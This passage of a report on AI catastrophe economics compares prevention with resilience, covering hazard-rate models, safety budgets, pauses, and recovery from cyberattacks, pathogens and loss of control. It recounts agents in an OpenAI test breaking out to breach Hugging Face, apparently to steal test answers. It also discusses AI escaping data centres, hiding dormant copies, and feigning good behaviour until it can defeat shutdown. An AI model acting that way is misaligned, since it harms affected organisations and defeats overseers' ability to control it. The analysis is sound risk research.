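For the first century, the two falling rates are almost impossible to tell apart. A planner concerned with the next few generations can treat them alike, while one concerned with the very long run can't. (Even the best case ignores natural disasters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that these threaten humanity's existence at a rate below one in 870,000 a year.)

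In Gan's scenario, the danger that continues after the sprint is of the survivable kind. Capable models remain in use, but their hazard keeps shrinking as safety knowledge accumulates. All the danger after the sprint adds up to about 12 months at its starting rate, so for budgeting it can be treated like a danger that ends.

It is much less certain that the real hazard rate will fall like this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, that writers have mostly asserted that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils" without defending the claim strongly. They also argue that halting technological progress wouldn't create safety. If the world returned to its condition in 1924, the yearly danger might be lower, but people would live through the same nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

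It would also be hard to confirm that the danger had become small. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on keeping people alive in space settlements, considers a target of a 99% chance of surviving a century, which requires a hazard rate of about one in 10,000 a year. The paper points out that a prototype which runs safely for ten years can't establish that the target has been met. Even if the true rate were a hundred times too high, at 1% a year, the prototype would have a 90% chance of lasting that long. A decade without an AI catastrophe would be similarly weak evidence that the danger had ended.

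### What prevention can achieve against an endless danger

If the yearly risk of an unsurvivable failure stays constant, prevention that lowers it once only delays the failure. Cutting the risk from 0.5% to 0.25% a year doubles the average wait from 200 years to 400, but the chance of surviving forever is still zero. If the risk starts at 0.5% and is already halving every 20 years, the same cut raises that chance from 87% to 93%. Making the risk halve every ten years, without the cut, has the same effect.

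An endless danger therefore increases the need for prevention that keeps improving. A safety technique that protects one generation of AI models helps for a while, but research methods and institutions that make each generation safer than the last can change the final outcome.

However, a longer danger can make a preventive measure less valuable. Suppose the hazard rate is 5% a year and a measure cuts it by a fifth for as long as the danger lasts. If the danger never ends, the measure extends humanity's average remaining time from 20 years to 25. If the danger ends after five years and a safe thousand years follow, the measure raises the chance of reaching them from 78% to 82%, which adds about 40 years on average. The measure is worth more in the second case because humanity has a long, safe future to protect.

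Some philosophers go further and argue that postponing failure can be harmful. According to *AI Safety* (2024), all defences against AI failures will eventually break down, and in the meantime they give AI systems time to become more powerful, so the later failure would do more damage than an early one. The paper makes this argument against both prevention and measures that limit damage. It exempts measures against specific known harms, such as an antiviral drug for a person whom an AI system is about to infect.

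Suppose a failure can happen only once, and the damage it would do grows by 2% a year. At a constant hazard rate of 5% a year, the average damage, without discounting, is 1.67 times what a failure would do today. If prevention cuts the rate to 4%, the average rises to twice today's damage. On these assumptions, the paper's argument holds and prevention makes things worse.

The argument fails if the danger ends. With the same numbers and a danger that lasts only 20 years, prevention lowers the expected damage from 0.75 to 0.66 times today's level, because many failures never happen. The argument also fails for an endless danger if people discount future harm faster than the damage grows. And it doesn't apply to failures that society survives and faces repeatedly, because prevention then reduces the number of failures instead of delaying a single one. The argument requires that the failure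 be unavoidable and happen only once, and that the damage keep growing quickly. Whether these conditions hold for AI is unclear, but assuming that failure is unavoidable amounts to assuming that the hazard rate never falls fast enough to leave a chance of avoiding it.

### How resilience can help with unsurvivable failures

Resilience can reduce this kind of danger only by making otherwise unsurvivable failures survivable. Making half of them survivable is worth as much as preventing half of them.

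*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* gives the example of a settlement that depends on two machines, either of which can do the whole job. Each breaks down independently about once in ten years, and disaster threatens only if one breaks while the other is under repair. Cutting the repair time from seven days to one lowers the rate at which this happens from 0.0384% to 0.0055% a year. Over a century, the chance of losing both machines falls from about 3.8% to 0.55%, even though neither machine is more reliable.

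The paper adds that the slowest repairs matter more than the average one, because a settlement's reserves must last until the repair is finished and a few very long repairs can use them up. It also calculates that if dangerous breakdowns begin once every ten years and people will accept only a one in 10,000 chance of lasting harm each year, recovery can fail at most once in a thousand attempts.

Eubanks shows what it would take for this kind of protection to work forever. In his example, someone stores data on hard drives that each have a 50% chance of failing in any year. The owner starts with one drive, adds another every year and replaces any that fail. The data survive as long as at least one drive gets through each year. They have a 29% chance of lasting forever, because the chance that all the drives fail in the same year shrinks rapidly as their number grows.

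As with layers of defence, the scheme depends on the drives failing independently. If there is a 0.1% chance each year of an event that destroys every drive at once, the chance of lasting a thousand years is at most 37%, and the chance of lasting forever is zero. More copies don't reduce this risk, so somebody has to make the event less likely every year.

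## What do economic models say about one-off and lasting catastrophic risk?

Economists who model AI catastrophe have mostly asked how much to spend on safety or how fast to build AI, not how to divide spending between prevention and resilience. Most of their models include only one kind of protective spending, usually called "mitigation". The models differ widely in how long they assume the danger lasts. In some it is a single event at a particular date, and in others it continues for as long as advanced AI exists.

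### One danger with a date

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models a country that faces a single risk of extinction from AI, ten years away in the main case. Until then, the country can divide its income between consumption and reducing that risk. If it survives, the danger is over.

Jones counts only the lives of people now alive. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10m when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). How much the country should actually spend depends on what the money achieves:

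spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10m is about 180 years' worth for an average American. If the risk is 1% and spending 1% more lowers it by only 0.01%, multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. Even a weak safety programme would justify spending nearly 2% of national income.

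Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and lost nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity. He says the comparison is rough, since the pandemic was short and few people think 4% was the ideal amount to give up.

His full model adds diminishing returns. In the main case the risk is 1%, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

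| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |

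Better safety technology doesn't always increase the safety budget. The budget falls if spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, because the money achieves little. It also falls if the same spending would remove 80%, because the country doesn't need to spend as much.

A longer wait before the danger lowers the share of GDP spent each year but raises total spending, from about 0.8 years' worth of GDP over five years to two years' worth over 20. People with more time to prepare can spread the cost, and they have fewer years of life left to protect when the danger comes.

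In this model, though, a longer window delays the danger without prolonging it, because the total risk is 1% whether it strikes in five years or 20. If the risk instead built up at about 1% a decade, the total would be 0.5% after five years and 2% after 20. Putting those figures into Jones's formula, with everything else unchanged, gives a best spending level of about 5% of GDP for the five-year danger, 16% for the ten-year one and 14% for the 20-year one. The pattern in the table then disappears, and the five-year danger warrants the least spending instead of the most.

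Because the main assumptions are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew their values at random from ranges such as 0% to 2% for the risk and five to 20 years for the wait. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or spending achieved too little. Allowing risks of up to 10% raised the average to 20.7%.

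These percentages depend heavily on the ranges, and nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar removes. The model also assumes that a safety measure from the first year works just as well in the tenth. It defines mitigation as anything that lowers the chance of extinction, which could include research on controlling AI or a refuge stocked with food. The model can support a large total budget, but it can't show how to divide one, and it leaves out the benefit of limiting damage from failures that people survive.

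### A danger that outlasts the arrival of AI

Jones's assumption of a single dangerous moment is the main thing that *The Economics of p(doom)* changes. Its subject is transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Such a system could be safe when it arrives and become deadly later. The paper therefore splits the chance of doom into two paths:

chance of doom = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

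Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions, and p₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the start. If the goals are right at first, p₄ is the chance that the system can't correct them when circumstances change. For example, it might keep expanding an industry after people discover that its pollution is lethal, and resist any attempt to change its instructions.

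If all four chances are 50%, the immediate path contributes 12.5% and the delayed path about 6%. Another of the paper's illustrative scenarios sets the chances at 70%, 90%, 40% and 60%, which gives 25% for the immediate path and 23% for the delayed path. A model with a single date would leave out nearly half of the danger in that scenario.

For the delayed danger, the paper uses a hazard rate that rises as consumption grows. In one version, it rises with the logarithm of consumption and has no upper limit. If, to use invented numbers, this adds 0.025 percentage points to the annual hazard rate every year, starting from zero, the rate is only 1% after 40 years. But humanity has a 29% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting two. In the other version, the hazard rate levels off at a ceiling, but extinction is still certain eventually.

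The paper's planner would accept a small one-off extinction risk (below 0.28%) in return for faster growth, but not a continuing one. This is partly because, in the paper's preferred calculations, each extra dollar adds less to people's welfare than the last, and total welfare can rise only up to a limit. With a commonly used degree of risk aversion, someone who consumes ten times the subsistence level already has 90% of the welfare that any amount of consumption could provide. Further growth can add only the remaining 10%, while a continuing risk keeps raising the total chance of extinction.

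The planner would also pay a great deal to remove the risk, even when it is low. This holds even if welfare can grow without limit, the only assumption under which gambling on AI can look attractive despite the danger. If nobody can eliminate the risk, the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. These results concern the value of a world without the danger, but Jones asks what each extra dollar of safety spending achieves, which is closer to what a budget office needs.

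A lasting danger can also require a safety budget that never stops growing. The paper cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner in which the hazard rises with consumption and falls as society devotes more of its output to safety. In that model, humanity avoids extinction only if the share of output left for consumption shrinks towards zero fast enough. In a simple case, the hazard is proportional to consumption multiplied by that share. If output doubles every 20 years and consumption stays constant, the share and the hazard both halve every 20 years. People get no poorer, but all economic growth goes to safety, whereas Jones's country can stop paying after ten years.

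*The Economics of p(doom)* leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, and nearly all the failures it models end in extinction or permanent loss of control. In the exception, the AI that runs the economy stops working. People would then have to rebuild with their own labour and whatever technology they could recover, and the paper leaves open whether they would succeed. Their capacity to recover could decide the outcome, but the model includes no spending on it.

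### Slowing down, pausing and the two kinds of hazard

How fast companies should build AI depends on where the danger comes from. Gan assumes that half of the danger is state hazard and half is step hazard. He calculates cumulative state hazard by multiplying the monthly danger at each level of capability by the months spent there, then adding up the results for all the levels.

Suppose a company's 18-month sprint has a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the company takes twice as long over every stage and learns nothing about safety in the extra time, the state part of the hazard, which grows with time, doubles. The step part, which comes from moving between stages, stays the same.

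| Share of the danger that is state hazard | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | At half speed, with no safety learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 75% | 87.5% |
| All | 75% | 94% |

Slowing down makes people safer only if they use the time to learn. If half the danger is state hazard, extra knowledge has to cut the hazard by a third for the company to break even. At the rate of learning in Gan's scenario, that takes just under five months of research, provided the knowledge is available from the start. If all the danger is state hazard, breaking even takes about eight months, and if none of it is, any learning reduces the risk.

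A pause stops only step hazard. It adds state hazard, and how much depends on the company's level of capability when it pauses. In Gan's scenario, state hazard is about 0.002 a month for the first model and about 0.6 for the last, so a one-month pause at the end adds as much exposure as a pause of about 21 years at the beginning. With the usual amount of safety research, pausing stops being worthwhile shortly before month 16.

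Gan also considers what happens if safety research achieves nothing. A rule that limits the computing power for AI development then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer at every level. A year's pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because the company keeps acquiring chips during the pause and then moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that rushing doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it does, the same pause could raise the risk.

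If regulators cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, the total risk can still grow as the dangerous period gets longer. Gan's cap of 0.049 a month would allow a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as he assumes, a company obeying the cap falls 52 months behind its original schedule, and the chance of catastrophe rises by 20 percentage points. The problem is worse for a danger that never ends.

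The assumed split also affects how productive safety research must be for a regulator to guarantee both the monthly cap and a delay of no more than a year. If all the danger is state hazard, Gan's workable plan needs research only 3% more productive than the theoretical minimum. With an even split, it needs research 21% more productive than the minimum, because the plan must then also cover the danger of each advance.

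Whether the danger ends also affects when it is best to spend. In older growth models, societies shift resources towards safety as they become richer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* finds instead that an AI company should do more of its safety research early. One reason is that the danger in its model stops when the AI sprint does, so safety knowledge gained near the end reduces risk for only a short time. In the model, taking extra computing power for safety research from customers, and using more of it early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The paper's answer on whether to take that computing power from customers or from capability research barely changes if the danger continues.

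Gan's two papers use the same model and main risk figures, so they don't confirm each other. Neither includes spending on resilience.

### Must the danger end for prevention to have enormous value?

Some philosophers value preventing extinction mainly for the sake of future generations. Whether that value is enormous depends on what happens after the present danger. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at roughly one in six, and thinks humanity could afterwards become safe for a very long time. Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, argues that a high risk today makes preventing catastrophe less valuable than Ord's view suggests, unless the danger soon falls to a very low level and stays there.

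Suppose that every century of survival is equally valuable and that the risk of extinction is r in each one. Humanity can expect (1 − r)/r more centuries. If people cut this century's risk by a tenth, from r to 0.9r, and later risks stay the same, they add 0.1 centuries to that total, whatever r is. When r is higher, the cut is more likely to prevent extinction, but the expected future it protects is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly.

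The result changes if this century is unusually dangerous. The next table assumes that the risk this century is one in six and that people cut it by a tenth.

| Risk in each later century | Centuries gained on average |
|---|---|
| One in six | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 167 |

The gain also depends on how soon the danger ends. If humanity must get through nine more centuries, each with a one-in-six risk, before a safe period of 10,000 centuries, the gain is about 32 centuries. The case for enormous value therefore requires a "time of perils" that is short and followed by great safety. Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual reasons for expecting this, such as growing human wisdom or settlements on other planets. Ord's case rests on the idea that humanity's power has outrun its wisdom for now and that deliberate effort could close the gap.

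The dispute over whether the danger will end matters much less for people alive today. Someone with 30 years left to live who faces a continuing extinction risk of 0.1% a year loses about 1.5% of those years on average. Jones's calculation would hardly change if the danger continued at that rate after his ten-year window, because he places no value on future generations. So a government that cares about its present citizens can justify a large safety budget without settling the dispute. The dispute also affects the size of the budget more than its split between prevention and resilience, since making an extinction-level failure survivable is worth as much as preventing it.

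### Models with both prevention and resilience

Climate economists have modelled the choice between prevention and resilience more fully. They use "mitigation" for cutting greenhouse-gas emissions, which is prevention, and "adaptation" for living with a warmer climate by building sea walls or changing crops, which is mostly resilience. *AD-DICE* (de Bruin, Dellink and Tol, 2009) adds adaptation as a separate choice to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. In the extended model, adaptation prevents most of the damage in the earlier decades, and emission cuts prevent most of it in the later ones.

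The reason is that the two kinds of spending work for different lengths of time. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted today stays in the air for centuries, so cutting emissions now reduces damage for a long time, although the benefit starts slowly. In AD-DICE, adaptation helps only in the decade when people pay for it, so they have to pay again each decade.

An invented example shows how the planning horizon can change which spending returns more. Suppose that $1bn of emission cuts saves $100m a year forever, starting in 20 years, while $1bn of adaptation saves $150m a year for ten years. At a 3% discount rate, adaptation returns $1.30 per dollar, and the same each time people renew it. Emission cuts return 47 cents per dollar if the planner counts benefits over 30 years, and $1.83 if the planner counts them forever. They return more than adaptation when the planner looks about 61 years ahead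 or further.

A lasting danger therefore favours prevention here, the reverse of the common claim about AI. This result follows from the assumption that adaptation is recurring spending. Later models, including AD-WITCH and newer versions of AD-DICE, also contain lasting adaptation, such as sea walls that lose value gradually. This narrows the difference between prevention and adaptation, so the balance depends on how quickly the defences wear out.

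Economic models of climate change apply only partly to AI. Keeping a dangerous AI model's weights private resembles cutting emissions, because nobody can undo a release. But another company may publish an equally capable model a year later, which would end the benefit early. Climate damage also mostly arrives gradually and leaves survivors who can adapt, so the climate models offer little guidance on a sudden loss of control of AI.

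*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes Compared to Artificial General Intelligence Safety* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compared resilience with AI safety directly. Resilient foods are foods that people could produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, if a nuclear war or volcanic eruption ruined harvests. The study's simulations, based partly on a survey of researchers who work on global catastrophes, gave a more than 80% chance that an extra dollar would be better spent on resilient foods than on AI safety.

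They also advised spending most of the money within a few years, because such a disaster could happen at any time. This is typical advice for a state risk.

The study is now mainly of historical interest because it came out before ChatGPT, and its judgements about the danger from AI and the money already going to AI safety are out of date. It also compared resilience to one danger with prevention of another. Resilient foods would help after an AI failure that ruined harvests or disrupted farming, but would do little against a capable AI system trying to kill everyone.

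## Which AI failures can a society survive and recover from?

Backups, stockpiles and trained staff help only if enough people survive an AI failure and remain free to use them. The value of resilience spending therefore depends on how much of the danger from AI comes from failures a society can survive, and on what the society has ready before they happen.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

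*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain of five events. A company develops an AI capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously (or the system itself acts dangerously), an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Refusing to build a dangerous system, or restricting access to it, breaks the chain at one of the first two events and is clearly prevention. The paper focuses more on the last three, where society has to adjust to whatever AI systems exist and whoever has them.

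Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to an arms manufacturer's staff to try to steal weapon designs. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for example by keeping staff contact details private. Defence makes the emails less likely to succeed once they arrive, for example by training staff to recognise them and letting only a few people open secret files. Remedy limits the damage once the criminals have the files. The manufacturer could keep some false designs on its servers so that buyers can't trust what the thieves are selling, but it would have to plant them before the theft.

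Avoidance is partly prevention and partly resilience, as DNA screening is. Bernardi and colleagues also use "resilience" in a special sense, to mean a society's capacity to adapt by repeatedly identifying new risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they work. For example, a society that is resilient in this sense can notice that a hospital needs backups, pay for them and test them.

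They expect prevention to become harder as AI becomes cheaper to build. The computing needed to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost an estimated $4.6m or more, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. A government can supervise a few large developers far more easily than hundreds of small ones. In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made societal resilience a separate international priority for AI safety research, because growing numbers of incidents showed that preventing harm was not enough. But they also point out that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Prevention therefore sometimes fails because those methods aren't used, which better incentives for AI companies might correct.

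The table applies avoidance, defence and remedy to four kinds of failure. The entries for cyberattacks and slow erosion are examples from Bernardi and colleagues, who make no claim about how well they work. The entries for pathogens come from Bengio and colleagues, and those for loss of control come from measures that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposed in May.

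| Failure | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Agreements to prosecute attackers across borders | Patching flaws early, sharing warnings | Backup power for hospitals, practised repairs |
| AI-assisted release of a pathogen | Screening of DNA orders and customers | Early detection, contact tracing, quarantine | Stockpiled vaccines, antibiotics and equipment |
| Loss of control of an AI system | Robots that stop working unless people regularly authorise them | Ability to cut off data centres, networks and power | Food and medicine supplies that can withstand the shutdown |
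| Slow erosion of human control | Limits on automating high-stakes decisions | Human approval, audits, protection for whistleblowers | Legal power to remove harmful AI decision-makers |

### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are usually the easiest of these failures to recover from, because most of the damage is to data, machines and services that people can rebuild. But an attack that shuts down hospitals or power grids can still kill people.

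The main difficulty is recovering from attacks on many places at once. Suppose a country's specialists can rebuild the computer systems of ten hospitals a month. If criminals attacked ten hospitals, all of them would be restored within a month, but if AI let them attack 200 together, the last would wait 20 months, even if every hospital had good backups. In that case, spending on more specialists would do more good than spending on backups.

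Repairs in one sector also depend on others. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained disrupted because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital that has only practised restoring its records with a working phone network may struggle to restore them when the network is down.

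AI also helps defenders. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, new models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. This makes software safer only if somebody fixes the flaws before attackers use them. Defenders used to be limited by how fast they could find flaws, but now they may be limited by how many people are available to repair and update systems.

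### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, and had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could really do. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test.

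Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs covering 9 to 13 July and found that the attacker had spent about two and a half days inside its systems, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It made the breach public on 16 July. Its statement, carried in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), said it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026), and later that month that the agents had also got into four accounts on other services during the attack.

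The intruder reached some internal datasets and several of the credentials that Hugging Face's services use. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) reports the company's initial finding that there was no evidence of changes to public models, user datasets or its software supply chain. Other organisations build on what they download from Hugging Face, so a hidden change could have spread the damage to them.

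The repairs combined recovery with new protection. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reports that it rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials and fixed the weakness that had let the intruder in. It also tightened the rules on what its systems will run and improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that had done most of the work. The plan in OpenAI's later technical report is mostly prevention and response, including stricter limits on network access, regular automated security tests, closer monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a centralised process for handling incidents. The report also recommends keeping the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks independent of one another.

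A failure that society survives can therefore make later failures less likely. If the danger lasts for decades, the lessons from an early failure protect people for longer, which is a reason to invest in detecting and investigating small incidents. But the lessons only help if people act on them. OpenAI's report lists two earlier warning signs from the same test environment. In May, agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they had caused an outage.

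This is good evidence that a well-staffed company can absorb an attack by AI agents, though most of it comes from the two companies involved. It is weaker evidence about worse attacks, because the agents were apparently trying to get test answers rather than destroy anything, and one company owned the main model and could switch it off.

### Pathogens

Switching off an AI system does not stop a disease it has already helped someone release. A society needs laboratories that can recognise an unusual outbreak, people who can trace contacts, and medical supplies within reach of patients.

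Early detection is especially valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially at first. If cases double every three days, an outbreak found 15 days earlier has gone through five fewer doublings and has 1/32 as many cases. A health service that can trace 1,000 cases would have a chance of containing an outbreak that would otherwise have reached 32,000 cases before anyone noticed it.

Recovery capacity helps less after a pandemic than after a cyberattack. A society can survive a pandemic and get its hospitals and trade back to normal, but most of the loss is deaths, which can't be reversed. This is a reason to put a larger share of the money into prevention and early defence. A society might not survive a sufficiently lethal and contagious pathogen.

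Prevention is far from reliable, however. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that AI models now outperform experts with PhDs on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently get around the models' safeguards. Bernardi and colleagues note that withholding this knowledge could also hinder scientists fighting disease. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage over defenders in biology and that AI may increase it.

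If that is right, buying only one kind of protection would be a mistake. DNA screening can stop some attackers, and early detection can limit the outbreaks caused by those who get through. Stockpiles of general supplies, such as protective equipment, help against more threats than a vaccine for one disease.

### Losing control of an AI system

A society might recover from losing control of an AI system, depending on how capable the system is and on what people can still switch off. Gruetzemacher uses the definition of loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". He argues that cases where control can be regained need plans for response and recovery. Where it can't be regained, no such plan can help once control is lost, so the only useful work is to change the conditions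 beforehand.

In the costly cases, people first have to contain the system by cutting off what it needs to operate: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Then they have to remove whatever is left of it. A hostile system might have hidden dormant copies on household devices, and if people restored the networks without finding them, they would be back where they started. Gruetzemacher distinguishes three levels of severity:

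| Level | What people shut down | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Local disruption, though repairs may still be difficult |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, cloud services or parts of the network | Severe damage to the economy and supply chains |
| 2 | Power and other critical infrastructure across large areas | Catastrophic, probably affecting billions of people through food, water and medicine |

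His example of a level 0 incident is an agent that escapes from one data centre onto the internet and attacks other computers until its developers notice and stop it. The Hugging Face breach happened two months after he published this and was broadly similar.

Gruetzemacher recommends different preparations for accidents and for deliberate resistance by an AI system. For accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too quickly for people to follow, the recommendation is automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when share prices plunge. An AI system that was deliberately resisting would try to get around such measures, so officials should escalate step by step and keep each step in place until they have checked that the threat is gone.

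He then describes two uses for resilience money. One is to move cases from "impossible" to "extremely costly". For example, governments could require robots to have hardware that stops them working unless people regularly renew a cryptographic authorisation. They could also require large power stations to have a physical shutdown switch that nobody can override through a computer. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence couldn't get around, so people don't have to outwit it.

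In the terms used for the other failures, this is mostly preparation for response. It would also make some unsurvivable failures survivable. But Gruetzemacher's approach requires experts to list every condition that human control depends on, and he says it is unclear who could manage such an ambitious project.

The other use is to make an emergency shutdown tolerable enough for officials to order it. Suppose they suspect that an AI system is beginning an attack that would kill 100 million people. Shutting down the power grid would stop the attack but kill 10 million. To minimise expected deaths, they should order the shutdown only if they think the chance of a real attack is above 10%. If stores of food, medicine and fuel cut the deaths from a shutdown to one million, the threshold falls to 1%. Officials could then act on weaker evidence, before the system had spread as far.

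If an attack would kill everyone, the more deadly shutdown would be worth ordering even at about a 0.13% chance of attack. But few leaders would cause ten million deaths on so small a chance, and Gruetzemacher thinks such a decision requires extremely high confidence. Making a shutdown less harmful might therefore change what leaders do even more than it changes the calculated threshold.

Lower thresholds also bring more false alarms. If officials order a shutdown whenever the chance of an attack is 1%, 99 in 100 of those shutdowns will be unnecessary. One unnecessary shutdown every decade would kill ten million people over a century, even with the stores. The longer the danger lasts, the more valuable it therefore becomes to have shutdowns that affect only a few data centres and better ways of telling real attacks from false alarms. Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification,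 its most serious gap for decision-makers.

He suggests starting with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, although he says no state has acted on their findings. Such preparations would help in other disasters too. He also thinks they could deter a hostile AI system, which would be less sure of winning if it knew that people could survive shutting everything down.

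### If a superintelligence leaves nothing to recover

Gruetzemacher attributes the lack of work on managing these incidents to an assumption that they are unmanageable, and cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of efforts to build superintelligence. The reasoning is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could work out the shutdown plans in advance and would behave well until it was able to defeat them. It would then leave nobody able to recover, so stockpiles and spare generators would not help.

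Physical safeguards address only part of this argument. Even if no computer can reach a switch, a superintelligence might persuade or deceive the person next to it. Gruetzemacher replies that good security would leave the system with only uncertain methods such as persuasion, which might fail or expose it. However, his examples assume that systems which are secure today would stay secure against a superintelligence, which the other side doubts. The safeguards would also have to exist almost everywhere, since a hostile system could retreat to a country without them.

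The pessimistic argument is weaker for less capable systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from unstoppable, and other systems may also act before they can win. Gruetzemacher adds that a system which expects its developers to replace it soon may take a risk while it can. Preparations could stop such a system even if they would fail against a more patient or more capable successor.

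The disagreement matters for budgets because resilience can only reduce the danger from systems that could still be stopped. Suppose 80% of the danger of permanently losing control comes from systems that no shutdown could stop. Perfect preparation would remove at most 20% of the danger, while prevention that halved every part of it would remove 50%. If only 20% of the danger came from unstoppable systems, preparation could remove up to 80%. Nobody knows the true share. People who think it is close to 100% should put their money for this risk into prevention, whether the danger lasts five years or forever.

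The share of failures that a society cannot recover from may also grow over time. As AI systems become more capable and economies depend on them more, a shutdown that would work today could become ineffective or too harmful to bear. If the danger lasts, preparations therefore have to keep improving, for the same reason that prevention does.

### Slow erosion of human control

People could also lose control without any AI system attacking them. Bernardi and colleagues describe companies, governments and armies handing decisions to AI because each change seems to save money or improve results. The work then becomes too complicated for people to check, so they rely on other AI systems to check it. Gruetzemacher calls this "slow capture", in which people lose control over years as their skills fade and oversight weakens.

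When people hand decisions to AI gradually, there may be no obvious moment to raise the alarm. A circuit breaker that reacts to sudden changes would never trip, and each small step might look reasonable to the people taking it. A society would need to decide in advance which decisions must stay with people, and check regularly that people can still make them. For example, a city that has let AI run its water supply for ten years may still have the legal right to switch the system off, but no longer have anyone who knows how to run the pumps.

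Recovery is possible early on. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments could remove harmful AI decision-makers much as competition authorities break up abusive monopolies. They also note that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections, which shows that a democracy can sometimes repair a flawed vote.

All of these remedies need courts, regulators and journalists that still work and that the public trusts. If the erosion weakens those institutions too, recovery becomes harder. Convincing AI-generated fakes can also let politicians dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms may become irreversible if nobody limits them in time, and note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

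This danger may well outlast the others. Even if researchers learned to make every AI system do exactly what its owners wanted, people could still let obedient systems make their decisions and forget how to make decisions themselves. Keeping people in practice requires recurring spending, because skills fade when nobody uses them. Practice protects against this slow erosion of human decision-making and also helps after a cyberattack, when staff may have to work without computers.

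### How well can anyone measure resilience?

To compare resilience with prevention, a planner needs to know how much harm each measure would avert. For AI, researchers have so far mostly measured whether countries and companies have prepared, which is easier than measuring whether those preparations would work.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing three characteristics of a country. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what the country can use immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more cybersecurity specialists.

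Gandhi and colleagues tested this on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. The exercise pointed to several weaknesses, including stockpiles and the supply of cybersecurity staff. But they had no standard for how much resilience is enough, so they couldn't tell whether Australia was adequately prepared, and they didn't attempt an overall score. Many of their sources were international rankings, which can show that a country does better than its neighbours but not that any of them is safe. They considered including loss of control but left it out because the necessary definitions were too underdeveloped.

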